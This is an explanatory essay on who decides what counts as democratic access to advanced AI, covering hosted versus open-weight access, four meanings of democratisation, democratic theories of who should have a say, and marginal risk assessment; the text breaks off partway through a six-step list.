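# Who decides what counts as democratic access to advanced AI

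## What access to AI is, and what a promise to democratise it can mean

Access to artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability to use, study or alter an AI model. Democratising AI means spreading that ability, or the money and decisions that go with it, beyond the few organisations that build the models. Companies, governments and researchers have declared this aim for about a decade, and most mean that more people should be able to use AI. But the word also suggests making decisions together, and a person can use a product every day without any say in who else gets it, on what terms, or when it stops working. The difference between using AI and having a say in those decisions matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because few companies can build them and some of their abilities are dangerous if misused. It became a practical matter in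 2026, when the US government began to influence who could use the strongest models.

Four groups take part in decisions about access. Developers are the companies and laboratories that train models, and they are the first to decide how others may access them. Governments can forbid, permit, fund or buy access, at least within their own borders. Civil society consists of organisations outside the state and business, such as charities, campaign groups and professional bodies, and most people would add universities and the press. These organisations can investigate and object, but they do not make laws and seldom own a frontier model. The public is everyone else, including third parties, whom an AI system affects even though they neither supply nor use it, such as someone whose voice a fraudster clones to deceive a relative.

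### Forms of access

Access to a model depends largely on where its weights are. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and users send requests through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests. In an open-weight release, the developer lets anyone download the weights. The table below lists the usual arrangements, from the one that gives outsiders the least access to the one that gives them the most. Its steps come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research on AI risks.

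| Form of access | What the user can do | What the provider can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Everything |
| Hosted, through an app | Make requests inside the provider's product | The account, any feature, the whole model |
| Hosted, through an API | Build other software on top of the model | The same, and with it whatever users have built |
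| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Train the model further for a special purpose | The same, including the user's adapted version |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter, copy and pass on the model | Future versions, but no existing copy |
| Weights, code and data, with licence limits | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | Legal permission, which is hard to enforce |
| Weights, code and data, without limits | All of this for any purpose | No existing copy and no permission |

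Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Their developers publish the weights but keep the training data and code private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

The big step in the table is from hosted access to open weights. A provider that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, limit the number of requests, cut off an account, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, lists these controls, and the provider loses all of them over a downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run more cheaply and pass on the result, all without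 the developer knowing. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that someone else kept. Similarly, a government can order a company to switch off a hosted model, but no single order can switch off every copy of a released one. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasises what a developer does before release.

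A trusted-access programme gives a model, or its riskier abilities, only to users whom the provider has vetted. It can fall in more than one row of the table, because a provider can vet people for a hosted service or for a download. If a vetted user of a hosted model proves dishonest, the provider can close the account. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes downloads for credentialed researchers only for some frontier models, an arrangement that works only as long as every researcher keeps the file private. Meta tried a similar approach in early 2023 with its language model LLaMA, giving the weights to academics and others case by case. About a week later, the weights were on a public file-sharing network.

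For users, hosted access has the drawbacks of renting. Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, an open-weight developer, makes this comparison in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), where he says that three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of US enterprises' API use in production. A provider may also withdraw access for reasons unrelated to safety. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers to its model Kimi K3 three days after unveiling it, because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days so that other companies could host the model too.

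The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about people who could misuse the models, but it applies equally to honest users. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure and computing, which 27 per cent named. A right to download is therefore more useful to a university with a computing cluster than to a village school. It is still more useful than it used to be, because the best open-weight models are now close to the frontier, about four months behind by Mozilla's estimate.

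### Four meanings of democratisation

The phrase "democratising AI" is imprecise because access takes so many forms. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four aims behind AI companies' statements.

Democratisation of use means making AI easier or cheaper for many people to use. Microsoft spoke of taking AI "from the ivory towers", and Stability AI promised that billions of people would make art with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Democratisation of development means bringing more people into building AI. With French public funding, more than 1,000 volunteers around the world spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that worked in 46 languages. Publishing model weights, grants of computing time, training courses and tools that need no programming all serve this aim.

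Democratisation of profits means sharing the earnings from AI through taxes, gifts or a commitment made in advance. The Windfall Clause is a proposal for such a commitment, under which a firm binds itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they ever pass a very high threshold, such as one per cent of the world's economic output. Democratisation of governance means spreading influence over decisions about who may build, use and share AI, and which risks are worth taking for its benefits.

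These aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that designs drug molecules. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, and a malicious user could search for new poisons with it. Publishing the weights would help democratise development, because small laboratories everywhere could build on them. But if the people who would live with the risk preferred, after a fair process, that only licensed researchers hold the tool, democratising governance would require restricting it, and the developer could not honour both aims. The benefits might still reach everyone, since any patient could take a medicine that a licensed laboratory discovered.

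The release of Stable Diffusion shows the same tension. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended the open release on the ground that no "centralised, unelected entity" should control such a powerful technology. Seger, in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratisation"?*, found this ironic because giving everybody a tool that can make both art and damaging fake pictures of real people was a large governance decision, and one company made it alone. Millions of people gained use of the model, but neither they nor the people in the fake pictures had a vote on whether to release it.

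Seger and colleagues conclude that democratising the governance of AI takes precedence over democratising its use, development and profits. They argue, roughly, that more access to any of these three can do good or harm, so it is not good in itself. Whether it is desirable in a given case depends on the interests and values of the people it will affect, and a democratic process is the means of finding out what those people want and settling their disagreements. Such processes often lead to restrictions, as with speed limits, prescription medicines and gun laws. So if the public would choose to restrict a model, a company that releases it anyway has made it available but has not democratised it. They call "AI democratisation" a mostly unfortunate term and advise people who mean availability to say "broad accessibility".

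The argument is persuasive about what the word ought to mean, but it depends on a process that may not exist. A dissident under an authoritarian government cannot wait for a fair public decision about access. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, presents open weights as the one thing that lets activists fight such governments. Seger and colleagues concede that ordinary democratic institutions stop at the borders of democratic states. They place some hope in international citizens' assemblies, but these so far have little power to bind anyone.

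Access arguably also supports governance. Outsiders who can inspect a model can check its developer's claims, and a public that must rely entirely on those claims is poorly placed to make decisions. This is a good reason to give auditors and researchers access, but it does not clearly justify giving everyone the weights, since hosted and vetted access allows at least some of this checking.

The balance favours governance, at least for the most dangerous abilities, because a public that restricts a model can still decide to release it later. Once the model is on a hundred thousand hard drives, the public can no longer choose to restrict it. This reasoning has less force for models that add little to what people could already do.

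### What makes a decision democratic

If governance has this priority, it matters what kind of decision counts as democratic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Democracy* defines democracy as a method of collective decision making with "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage". Under this definition, a collective decision is one made for a group and meant to bind all its members. The group may be a state, a firm, a club or an international body. The equality can be thin, as when each person has one vote, or deep, as when people also have an equal part in the debate beforehand. The definition leaves open whether democracy is a good idea in a particular setting.

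Millions of separate purchases are not a democratic process, even if the customers are equal, because each buyer decides only for himself or herself. A consultation in which a company collects comments and then does as it likes is not democratic either, because the contributors may be equal to one another, but only at a stage that is not essential to the decision. An assembly of a few hundred people can be democratic if each member has an equal part and the result binds the company or ministry that called it. An authority can hand over more or less of its power, and democracy levels, a scale from 0 to 5, grade how much it hands over.

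A democratic process is worth the trouble partly because it can give a decision legitimacy, meaning that the way the decision was made gives even people who disagree with it a reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of the word. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a ruler is legitimate if people believe so. In the normative sense, a ruler or decision must meet some standard of justification, whatever people believe. Seger and colleagues describe legitimacy as a state of acceptance that the process was fair and well considered, which is close to the descriptive sense. Using this definition to judge promises about AI is risky, because a company with good publicity can win acceptance for a process that does not deserve it.

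Philosophers also dispute whether a fair procedure is enough to make a decision legitimate, or whether the result must be decent as well. John Rawls thought that institutions could be legitimate but unjust, because legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice. By that reasoning, if a public fairly decided to keep a useful model from people who need it, the losers would have a reason to comply, but also every reason to campaign for a different decision.

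### How researchers use the word

People who build AI have mostly not used the word in this sense. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, searched all papers published before 24 November 2023 by three leading machine learning (ML) conferences and the main archive of research on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. They extracted every sentence with a word containing "democra", except "democrats", which gave 4,203 excerpts. They then removed the names of organisations, sample data and other irrelevant uses, partly by program and partly by hand, and kept 916 excerpts from 506 papers.

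Two of the researchers labelled each excerpt by theme and by the values that it linked to democracy. Democratisation was the most common theme, with 213 papers. Another 67 dealt with things that democracy needs, 58 with dangers to it, and 35 with mathematical versions of ideas such as voting. Papers about democratisation overwhelmingly linked it with access, ease of use and lower cost, while papers that mentioned democracy in other ways linked it with debate, deliberation and diversity. Of the democratisation papers, 59 per cent did not explain how democratisation would come about, and 75 per cent named no goal for it. The researchers also read 30 of these papers in full and found none that considered exactly what it was democratising or planned how to do it.

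Some kinds of label were more reliable than others. The two annotators' agreement was 0.97 for themes that a text stated outright, but only 0.35 for the finer concepts, which they chose from 110 options. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A single author labelled the causes and goals.

A second reader probably wouldn't overturn the contrast between access and deliberation, because it is so large. The search term is a more serious limit, since it misses research on public participation that never uses a word containing "democra". The sample also ends in 2023, and some later work addresses the harder meaning. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), for example, is explicitly about governance and applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

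### Testing a promise

Someone who meets a promise to democratise AI, in a company's manifesto or a minister's speech, can take it apart with five questions.

1. What does the promise distribute: use, a part in development, profits, or influence over decisions?
2. To whom does it go, and can those people take it up in practice?
3. Who can withdraw it?
4. Who decided on these terms, and did the people affected have an equal part at an essential stage?
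5. What event or number would show that the promise had failed?

OpenAI put democratisation first among the five principles that its chief executive published on 26 April 2026. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that power could be held by a few companies controlling superintelligence or, in a decentralised way, by people, and that OpenAI wanted the latter. The principle calls for both giving everyone access to AI and ensuring that "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes", and not only by AI laboratories.

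The first part offers the use of AI to as many people as possible, but OpenAI can withdraw it. Altman wrote that users should have as much freedom as the company could reasonably allow, and that there might be periods when it would trade some of their empowerment for resilience against new risks. That may well be sensible, but OpenAI would judge when such a period had come. The second part is a promise about governance, and it is unusually plain for a company. But Altman did not specify a process, which decisions it would cover, who would be entitled to take part or when it would begin. The principles themselves came from the company. For judging whether the promise has failed, the post offers only a commitment to be open about when and why the principles change. A reader could apply a stricter test by asking whether a process outside OpenAI has decided who gets a model, and whether OpenAI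 has carried out that decision against its own preference.

Altman suggested that governments might need new economic models to let everyone share in the value that AI creates, which leaves the sharing of profits mainly to governments. He hardly mentions development. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019, but the principles do not commit it to releasing more. *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, criticises Altman for presenting a world of well-equipped users as the alternative to concentrated power without mentioning many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain at the centre and still describe itself as decentralising. The article also questions how democratic decisions fit with the millions that AI laboratories spend on political lobbying. It would be unfair to expect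 a short statement of principles to set out the rules of an assembly, but the post offers only use of AI, and the governance it promises has yet to be built.

Open-weight developers make a wider claim. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, jointly produced the framework by Tse and colleagues. Tse and colleagues say that open weights let people outside a few powerful states and laboratories build AI, test it, benefit from it and help govern it. This comes close to claiming all four kinds of democratisation.

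The claim largely holds for use and development. Anyone may download the weights, so a hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company, and a university can adapt it to a language that large firms ignore. Those who cannot pay for the computing power must rely on someone else to host it. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, so recipients have lasting access to that version, which OpenAI's users do not. But a model does not stay at the frontier for long, and its developer may keep the next set of weights private. Profits spread to the extent that new firms can enter the market, but no one has to share earnings.

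Tse and colleagues argue that open weights give more people influence over how AI is developed, evaluated and governed. Each holder does govern their own copy, and outside researchers can find and publicise flaws. But the decision to release affects everyone, including people who will never download anything, and spreading copies gives them no vote on it. They acknowledge that the benefits of openness do not settle whether a developer should release a particular frontier model, and they want that decided by an assessment of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Such an assessment can be careful and honest without being democratic. One could check whether open release has failed to democratise AI by counting who runs the models and where, although the developer itself can no longer see this once the weights are out.

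It also matters which model a developer opens. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay that warned against superintelligence controlled by a select few and called for advanced AI to be "broadly distributed". Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a lightweight model for personal computers, with the essay, and that developers would get "a way" to reach the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Glimmer is much smaller than the leading models of Meta's rivals, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026). Although the essay was about distributing the most advanced AI, the weights that people could download that day were not those of a frontier model.

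In the rivalry between the United States and China, "democratic AI" also means AI that comes from democratic countries. The label does not itself give anyone access, although a government or company may accompany it with an offer, usually of hosted models or data centres for friendly countries. Both the provider and its home government may be able to withdraw what they offered. Democracy in the encyclopedia's sense depends on how a group makes decisions, so a company does not become democratic by being based in a democracy. Its directors can still decide who gets a model just as directors elsewhere would.

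The label has some basis, because well-functioning democracies tend to protect fair trials and free expression far better than other states, and a company in one of them faces courts, journalists and a legislature that voters can replace. When that legislature passes a law on access to AI, its citizens have had a share in governance through their representatives, but people in countries that import the model have not. The label also doesn't promise anyone a part in development or profits. And if it applies to anything democratic countries produce, it is a poor promise, because nothing the maker does could show it to be false.

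A model's origin can also be a poor guide to who benefits from it. According to Mozilla, in August 2026 eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers' models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. An activist who follows the *Journal of Democracy* essay and looks for a model that no government can switch off may well choose one that the label excludes.

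## Deciding who should have a say over access

A decision about access to AI can be democratic only if the right people take part in it, and committed democrats can disagree about who those people are. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of a referendum on the status of Northern Ireland, which could be open only to its residents or to everyone in the United Kingdom. An old-style Unionist would take the United Kingdom as the natural electorate, while an Irish nationalist would see that as a kind of gerrymandering. The people entitled to take part in a decision, directly or through representatives, are its constituency. Different constituencies may well reach different results, so whoever chooses the constituency has a large influence on the decision.

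Suppose a company must decide whether to publish the weights of a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Software makers could use the model to find and fix flaws in their products, but criminals could use it to find the same flaws and break into hospitals and banks that have not yet installed the fixes. The company could publish the weights now, publish them after giving vetted users six months to fix flaws, or permanently restrict the model to vetted users. Its customers, the citizens of its home country and the people who depend on the software all have some claim to a say, and they would probably disagree about which option to choose.

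### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

The political theorist Frederick Whelan described this difficulty in 1983 as the boundary problem. Before a group can vote on who belongs to it, someone must decide who may vote. If that decision must also be democratic, it needs its own electorate, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about boundaries, because democracy is a method for groups that already exist. Robert Dahl had complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected the question.

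One answer is to accept whatever group history has produced. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that every people must define itself, even if it excluded some members because of their sex or race. Dahl replied that by that standard Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Song (2012) concludes in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that democracy includes values, above all equality, as well as procedures, and that these values can help identify who should have a say.

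Arrhenius rejects Whelan's regress because who is affected by a decision depends on people's interests and the decision's consequences, which one can investigate without holding a vote. Similarly, utilitarians do not ask a majority to define well-being. The regress would also stop once everyone was included. This answers the logical puzzle well, but someone still has to establish the facts. For the flaw-finding model, that would probably be the developer, which knows the most about the model and may also have the most to gain from a narrow constituency.

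### Everyone affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it. In an example from Arrhenius, the principle explains why Icelanders need not have a say over a local school board's curriculum in Texas, but perhaps should have one over the use of hair spray that destroys the ozone layer. Fung and Gray begin *The All-Affected Principle* with a novel in which a billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from Texas, creating winners and losers all over the world. Publishing a powerful model is similar, since one organisation does it and people everywhere live with the results.

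The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that the principle is hard to state coherently. Who is affected by a decision depends on its outcome, which depends on who makes it. If the company publishes its model's weights and someone uses the model to break into a hospital, the patients had a claim to a say all along, but if the company keeps the model private and no break-in happens, they seem to have had none. Goodin therefore counted everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome. But someone must also choose which questions to put to a vote, and almost anyone might be affected by some question that could come up. He accepted that virtually everyone in the world would then be entitled to vote on virtually everything.

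For the flaw-finding model, the constituency would be everyone who depends on the software. A common operating system has billions of such people, including some who have never owned a computer but whose clinic uses one. Few of them would ever run the model, and most would benefit from repairs, so they would probably want vetted users to get access first. Software makers in countries where the company vets nobody might prefer immediate release.

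The usual objection is that nobody could run such a vote, let alone assemble a new electorate for each decision. Arrhenius replies that the principle is an ideal for judging real procedures and can be correct even if nobody can apply it directly. Song's deeper worry is that citizens need equal rights, a real chance to exert influence, and enough solidarity to listen to one another and sometimes give way, which a constituency that covers the world or changes with every issue can hardly provide. According to a reader's notes (2021) on his *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin himself fell back on international law to compensate people for decisions in which they had no vote. Compensation would help a hospital that had lost money, but it would not give a patient any influence over the release.

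The principle also covers too many kinds of decision. Robert Nozick pointed out that a rejected suitor is deeply affected by someone's choice of spouse but should have no vote on it. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts that even in an ideal world, where no one would need to be excluded from voting, there should still be limits on what people vote about.

### Everyone subject to the rule

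A narrower principle, based on personal autonomy, gives a say to everyone who must obey a decision. Coercing people makes them instruments of someone else's will. According to the democratic version of the argument, the only adequate justification for this is to let them take part in making the rule.

Who should have a say over access to the flaw-finding model depends on what the rule is. If it is the company's terms of service, the people who must obey it are mainly customers. They want the tool and can use it to check their own software, so they would probably vote for wide access, although customers that also run hospitals or banks might hesitate. If the rule is a law about releasing models, everyone who lives under that law has a claim, including foreign residents who cannot vote in national elections.

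But a decision can do great harm to people whom it does not bind. Arrhenius mentions the Danes, who do not have to obey Swedish law but would like a say in the maintenance of nuclear plants just across the water from Copenhagen. This objection is particularly serious for AI access, because publishing a model orders nobody to do anything. If a hospital loses its records as a result, its patients are harmed even though no rule bound them. A restriction, by contrast, binds everyone who would have liked to download the model. So the principle tends to give a say to the people a restriction would frustrate, but not to those it would protect.

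The principle can also include far more people than its supporters expect. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argues that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners should have a say in them. The same reasoning would apply if the developer's government barred foreigners from using the model. David Miller has suggested a compromise in which representatives of foreigners put their concerns to the legislature before it decides. Song replies that this falls short of the principle, which entitles foreigners to at least an equal say in how far they may participate.

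Song would instead draw the boundary around the territorial state, because states can secure equal rights, sustain solidarity and give representatives a clear set of people to answer to. The constituency would be the citizens of the developer's country. They include both users of the model and potential victims, so they might well favour a delay. But Arrhenius imagines a US referendum on whether to test a nuclear weapon over Nevada or near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. Americans vote for the border, and if only citizens count, their decision is democratically unobjectionable. Citizens of the developer's country could similarly vote to publish the flaw-finding model as soon as their own hospitals were safe, while hospitals abroad were still exposed.

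### Influence in proportion to stakes

The principles so far sort people into those who have a say and those who do not. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much their interests depend on which option is chosen. Someone with no stake gets no power, and feeling strongly about an issue does not count as a stake. Equal votes therefore suit a national election in which citizens have roughly equal stakes. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little at stake impose heavy losses on people with a lot at stake.

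They back this up with a theorem about voting. Suppose that *I*(*x*) measures how well option *x* serves a person's interests, and that *f* is a function that makes a gain count for more when it goes to someone badly off. A person's vote between options *x* and *y* has weight |*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|, the size of the difference between the two options for that person. If everyone votes according to their interests, majority voting with these weights ranks the options by the sum of everyone's *f*(*I*), because one option beats another exactly when its supporters' total gains exceed its opponents' total losses, measured by *f*(*I*).

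The example below applies this to 60 software makers and 40 hospital patients, using invented scores. The scores already include the function *f*, and higher is better.

| | Publish now | Publish after six months | Vetted users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 60 software makers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Each of 40 patients | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum for all 100 people | 180 | 320 | 240 |

With one vote each, the software makers win and the company publishes now. With weighted votes, each maker's vote counts as 1 and each patient's as 5 in the choice between publishing now and waiting, so waiting wins by 200 to 60. The makers have the larger stake in the choice between waiting and never publishing, and waiting wins again, by 120 to 40. The patients care greatly about the delay but little about what happens afterwards, which is why Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes separately for every pair of options.

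Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should vote even if somebody can already measure their interests well, because one can often tell how much a person has at stake without knowing which option the person prefers. A hospital clearly has a large stake in the release, for example, but it might want the model at once to check its own systems. They also oppose giving experts extra votes, because knowing how software works does not entitle anyone to speak for other people's interests. A security researcher may rightly have more influence in the debate, but only by persuading others.

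The main difficulty is that whoever measures the stakes can determine the result. If each patient scored immediate publication at 4, it would win by 60 to 40, even with weighted votes. The developer and its critics would therefore argue about estimates of harm and benefit before anyone voted, and both would have a reason to exaggerate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice, and they offer their principle as a guideline without insisting on exact weights. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare this kind of weighting with a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. People would show what matters to them by how they divided their votes, but a patient who had never heard of the model would use none on decisions about it.

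Giving people a say in proportion to their stake does not make the constituency much smaller either. Song points out that Latin Americans might deserve more say than US citizens over some US trade decisions. By the same reasoning, patients abroad could deserve more say over access than the developer's own customers, which few legislatures would accept.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that any general principle can identify the right group to make a decision. For example, a university could be right to let a whole department choose a new lecturer or to leave the choice to a committee with outside experts, depending on local conditions and the university's purpose. The candidates are the most affected, yet nobody thinks they should vote. Valentini suggests that being affected usually matters less for who should decide than for how they should decide, because those in charge ought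 to consider the interests of everyone affected.

This is plausible for hiring, where the university's purpose is clear and a rejected candidate can apply elsewhere. It is less reassuring when a company publishes a dangerous model. The company may say it considered the patients' interests, but the patients cannot check this or object in time. When nobody can undo a release, it seems best to start by giving a say to everyone who depends on the software, and to depart from that only for a stated reason, such as the need for a state to enforce the result. They need not all vote, since a much smaller group, perhaps chosen by lottery, could represent them.

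### When an authority should hand over a decision

Most decisions that AI companies make do not justify a democratic process. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) names three conditions that strengthen the moral case for an authority, such as a company or a regulator, to hand a decision over to one: the decision harms or benefits third parties in ways the authority does not itself experience, the people affected cannot easily or reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the process.

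The flaw-finding model clearly meets the condition about third parties. The company gets publicity and perhaps new business from a release, while a hospital bears the losses from a break-in. A restriction also harms outsiders, since a small software firm that fails the vetting cannot use the model to find flaws in its own software. Customers can easily opt out by cancelling a subscription, but patients do not choose their hospital's software and could hardly avoid every institution that uses it.

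It is less certain whether the effects justify the cost. If free tools already find most of the same flaws, publishing the weights changes little, and the company might as well decide alone. If the model finds thousands of flaws that nobody else can find, even an expensive process is worthwhile. The cost also depends on how often the process runs. Consulting the public about every new model would be expensive, but the public could instead set the release requirements once and have experts apply them. Ovadya and colleagues give safety thresholds for release as an example of a decision that may meet their conditions.

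The conditions show when a company should stop deciding alone, but not who should decide instead. They point towards the all-affected principle, because they concern people who cannot escape the effects.

### Himmelreich's objections

Some critics think wider participation is a mistake even in cases like this one. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) makes five objections to the demand that more people take a larger part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

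He argues that the demand has weak grounds because it does not meet any need for legitimacy. A state must justify itself to the people it coerces, but it is not obvious that a company owes the public a vote whenever it releases a product. This argument is convincing for a photo editor or a chess program, but less so for the flaw-finding model, because exposing people to a danger they cannot avoid is a way of exercising power over them, even if nobody gives them an order. A defender of participation must still explain why car makers and chemical firms, which also impose risks on strangers, may answer to a regulator instead of an assembly.

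He also considers participation redundant, because legislatures, courts and agencies already deal with dangerous products, and a new assembly might only make it less clear who is responsible. The strength of this objection varies by country. If an agency can already stop a release, a second body needs a good justification. But an assembly would duplicate nothing where no agency has that power, or where the people at risk live under another government.

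Participation takes a great deal of time and money, and Himmelreich argues that this leads to injustice. Song explains that this can happen because people with little money tend to have little spare time for politics, so an open invitation attracts those who are already well placed. Organisers can reduce this bias by paying participants and choosing them by lottery. But the money could be spent on other things, and a struggling hospital might benefit more from new software than from a seat in a discussion.

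His fourth objection is that participation is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own, because the public can overlook things that matter. People who have just read about an attack on a hospital might vote to withhold the model, forgetting that the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software badly need help finding flaws. Good information and testimony from people who aren't taking part make this less likely but can't rule it out. Experts and executives have blind spots too, so the public should be compared with the body that would otherwise decide.

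Finally, in perhaps his best point, Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. If poor hospitals suffer most from break-ins because they run old software, they need money and technicians, and a vote on one model will not provide either. But a vote could at least delay the model's release until help arrives, and people without any influence over such decisions may never get that help.

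Himmelreich proposes instead to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For the flaw-finding model, this could mean that a cybersecurity agency consults hospitals and software makers before allowing or stopping a release, publishes its reasons, and answers to an elected committee afterwards. Such an agency could act faster than an assembly and could compel the company to obey. It is probably the better choice for routine cases in a well-run democracy. But it represents only the people of one state, and it depends on a government willing to give it power and some independence.

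*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) replies to sceptics more generally. It argues that eight arguments against democratisation are plausible at first glance but mistaken.

### Users, regulators, shareholders and speed

Other critics would leave the decision to people or institutions that already have it. Libertarians hold that individuals know their own interests best and should choose for themselves which AI to use, as long as they do not harm others. Ovadya and colleagues largely agree, but make exceptions for harm to third parties, effects on society, and cases where people's behaviour differs sharply from what they would want on reflection. They add that users often cannot easily switch from AI systems built into their devices. The exception for harm to others covers the flaw-finding model, since a customer who downloads it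 is also choosing for other people. The exception for unreflective choices is more dangerous, because almost any majority could use it to overrule habits it dislikes.

Ovadya and colleagues consider government regulation crucial but insufficient, because companies know more about their models and can act sooner, some governments are undemocratic, and AI crosses borders. They suggest that companies could try out democratic processes first and governments could adopt those that work. Leaving the matter to government regulation may still seem simpler, especially as companies have a poor record of dealing with the wider effects of their products. A company's knowledge is a reason to make it share information, but not necessarily to let it organise the decision. A company can also usually stop a process that it started voluntarily, and in the meantime the process may serve as an argument against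 regulation.

State ownership would not settle who should have a say either. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), a response to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to put half of the largest AI firms into public ownership, argues that elites could keep control of a nationalised company. It also describes workers whose jobs AI threatens as quite possibly the technology's largest stakeholders. That may be true of AI in general, but a software tester who might lose work has a different stake in the release of the flaw-finding model from a patient who might miss an operation. Workers would represent the patient only by accident. Stehr's *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy* (2022) similarly argues that democracy within companies should extend beyond their workers.

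Defenders of shareholders say that a company serves society best by maximising its profits, so directors should not give power away. Ovadya and colleagues reply that this holds only if the company pays for the harm it does to others, which generally requires effective government action. They also argue that a democratic process can be good for business, because it costs less than a forced reorganisation or a loss of public trust. But this business case would disappear if the public asked the company to withhold its most profitable model, which is when the process would matter most. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* notes that corporations habitually drift from a social mission towards financial self-interest, and that even people who know what the public wants may struggle to turn it into workable constraints. A promise to accept the public's decision is therefore much more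 credible if a law or the company's charter enforces it.

The last objection is that participation takes too long and would let less democratic countries get ahead. Ovadya and colleagues answer that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better ones, and that a country that wants to defend democratic values should be willing to practise them. They add that good decisions may even speed up innovation. This is more a hope than a finding. Open-weight models follow closely behind the frontier, so if an assembly took six months to consider the flaw-finding model, someone else might publish a similar one before it finished. Agreeing in advance on the conditions for release would avoid most of the delay, but the participants would have to write rules for abilities that no model has yet shown.

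## Working out who bears the risks and who gains from wider access

People can hardly have a useful say over access to AI if they do not know how each option would affect them. A model's developer usually knows its own costs and revenue but has little reason to count losses that fall on others. An assessment that outsiders can check starts with a list of the groups the decision affects. The assessor then compares each form of access with what people can already do, and records harm, benefit and control separately for each group.

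The table below does this for the company with the flaw-finding model, on the assumption that it publishes the weights at once.

| Group | Possible harm | Possible benefit | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Lawsuits, loss of reputation | Publicity, customers for later models | None over existing copies |
| Large software makers | A race to fix flaws before criminals find them | Safer products | Full control of their own copy |
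| Volunteers who maintain free software | More reports of flaws than they can handle | A tool they could not otherwise get | Their own copy, if they can pay to run it |
| A hospital with old software | Break-ins | Safer software, once it installs the fixes | Little, without skilled staff |
| Its patients | Leaked records, delayed treatment | A safer hospital later on | None |
| Cloud companies | Little | Rent from people who run the model | Control of the hardware |

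The list includes the patients, although none of them will ever run the model, and the cloud companies, which did not build it. A single score for each group would hide the mix of gains and risks. The volunteers, for example, would gain a useful tool but come to depend on a cloud company to run it.

### Comparing a release with what already exists

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. It defines marginal risk as how much these models increase harm from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible.

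1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
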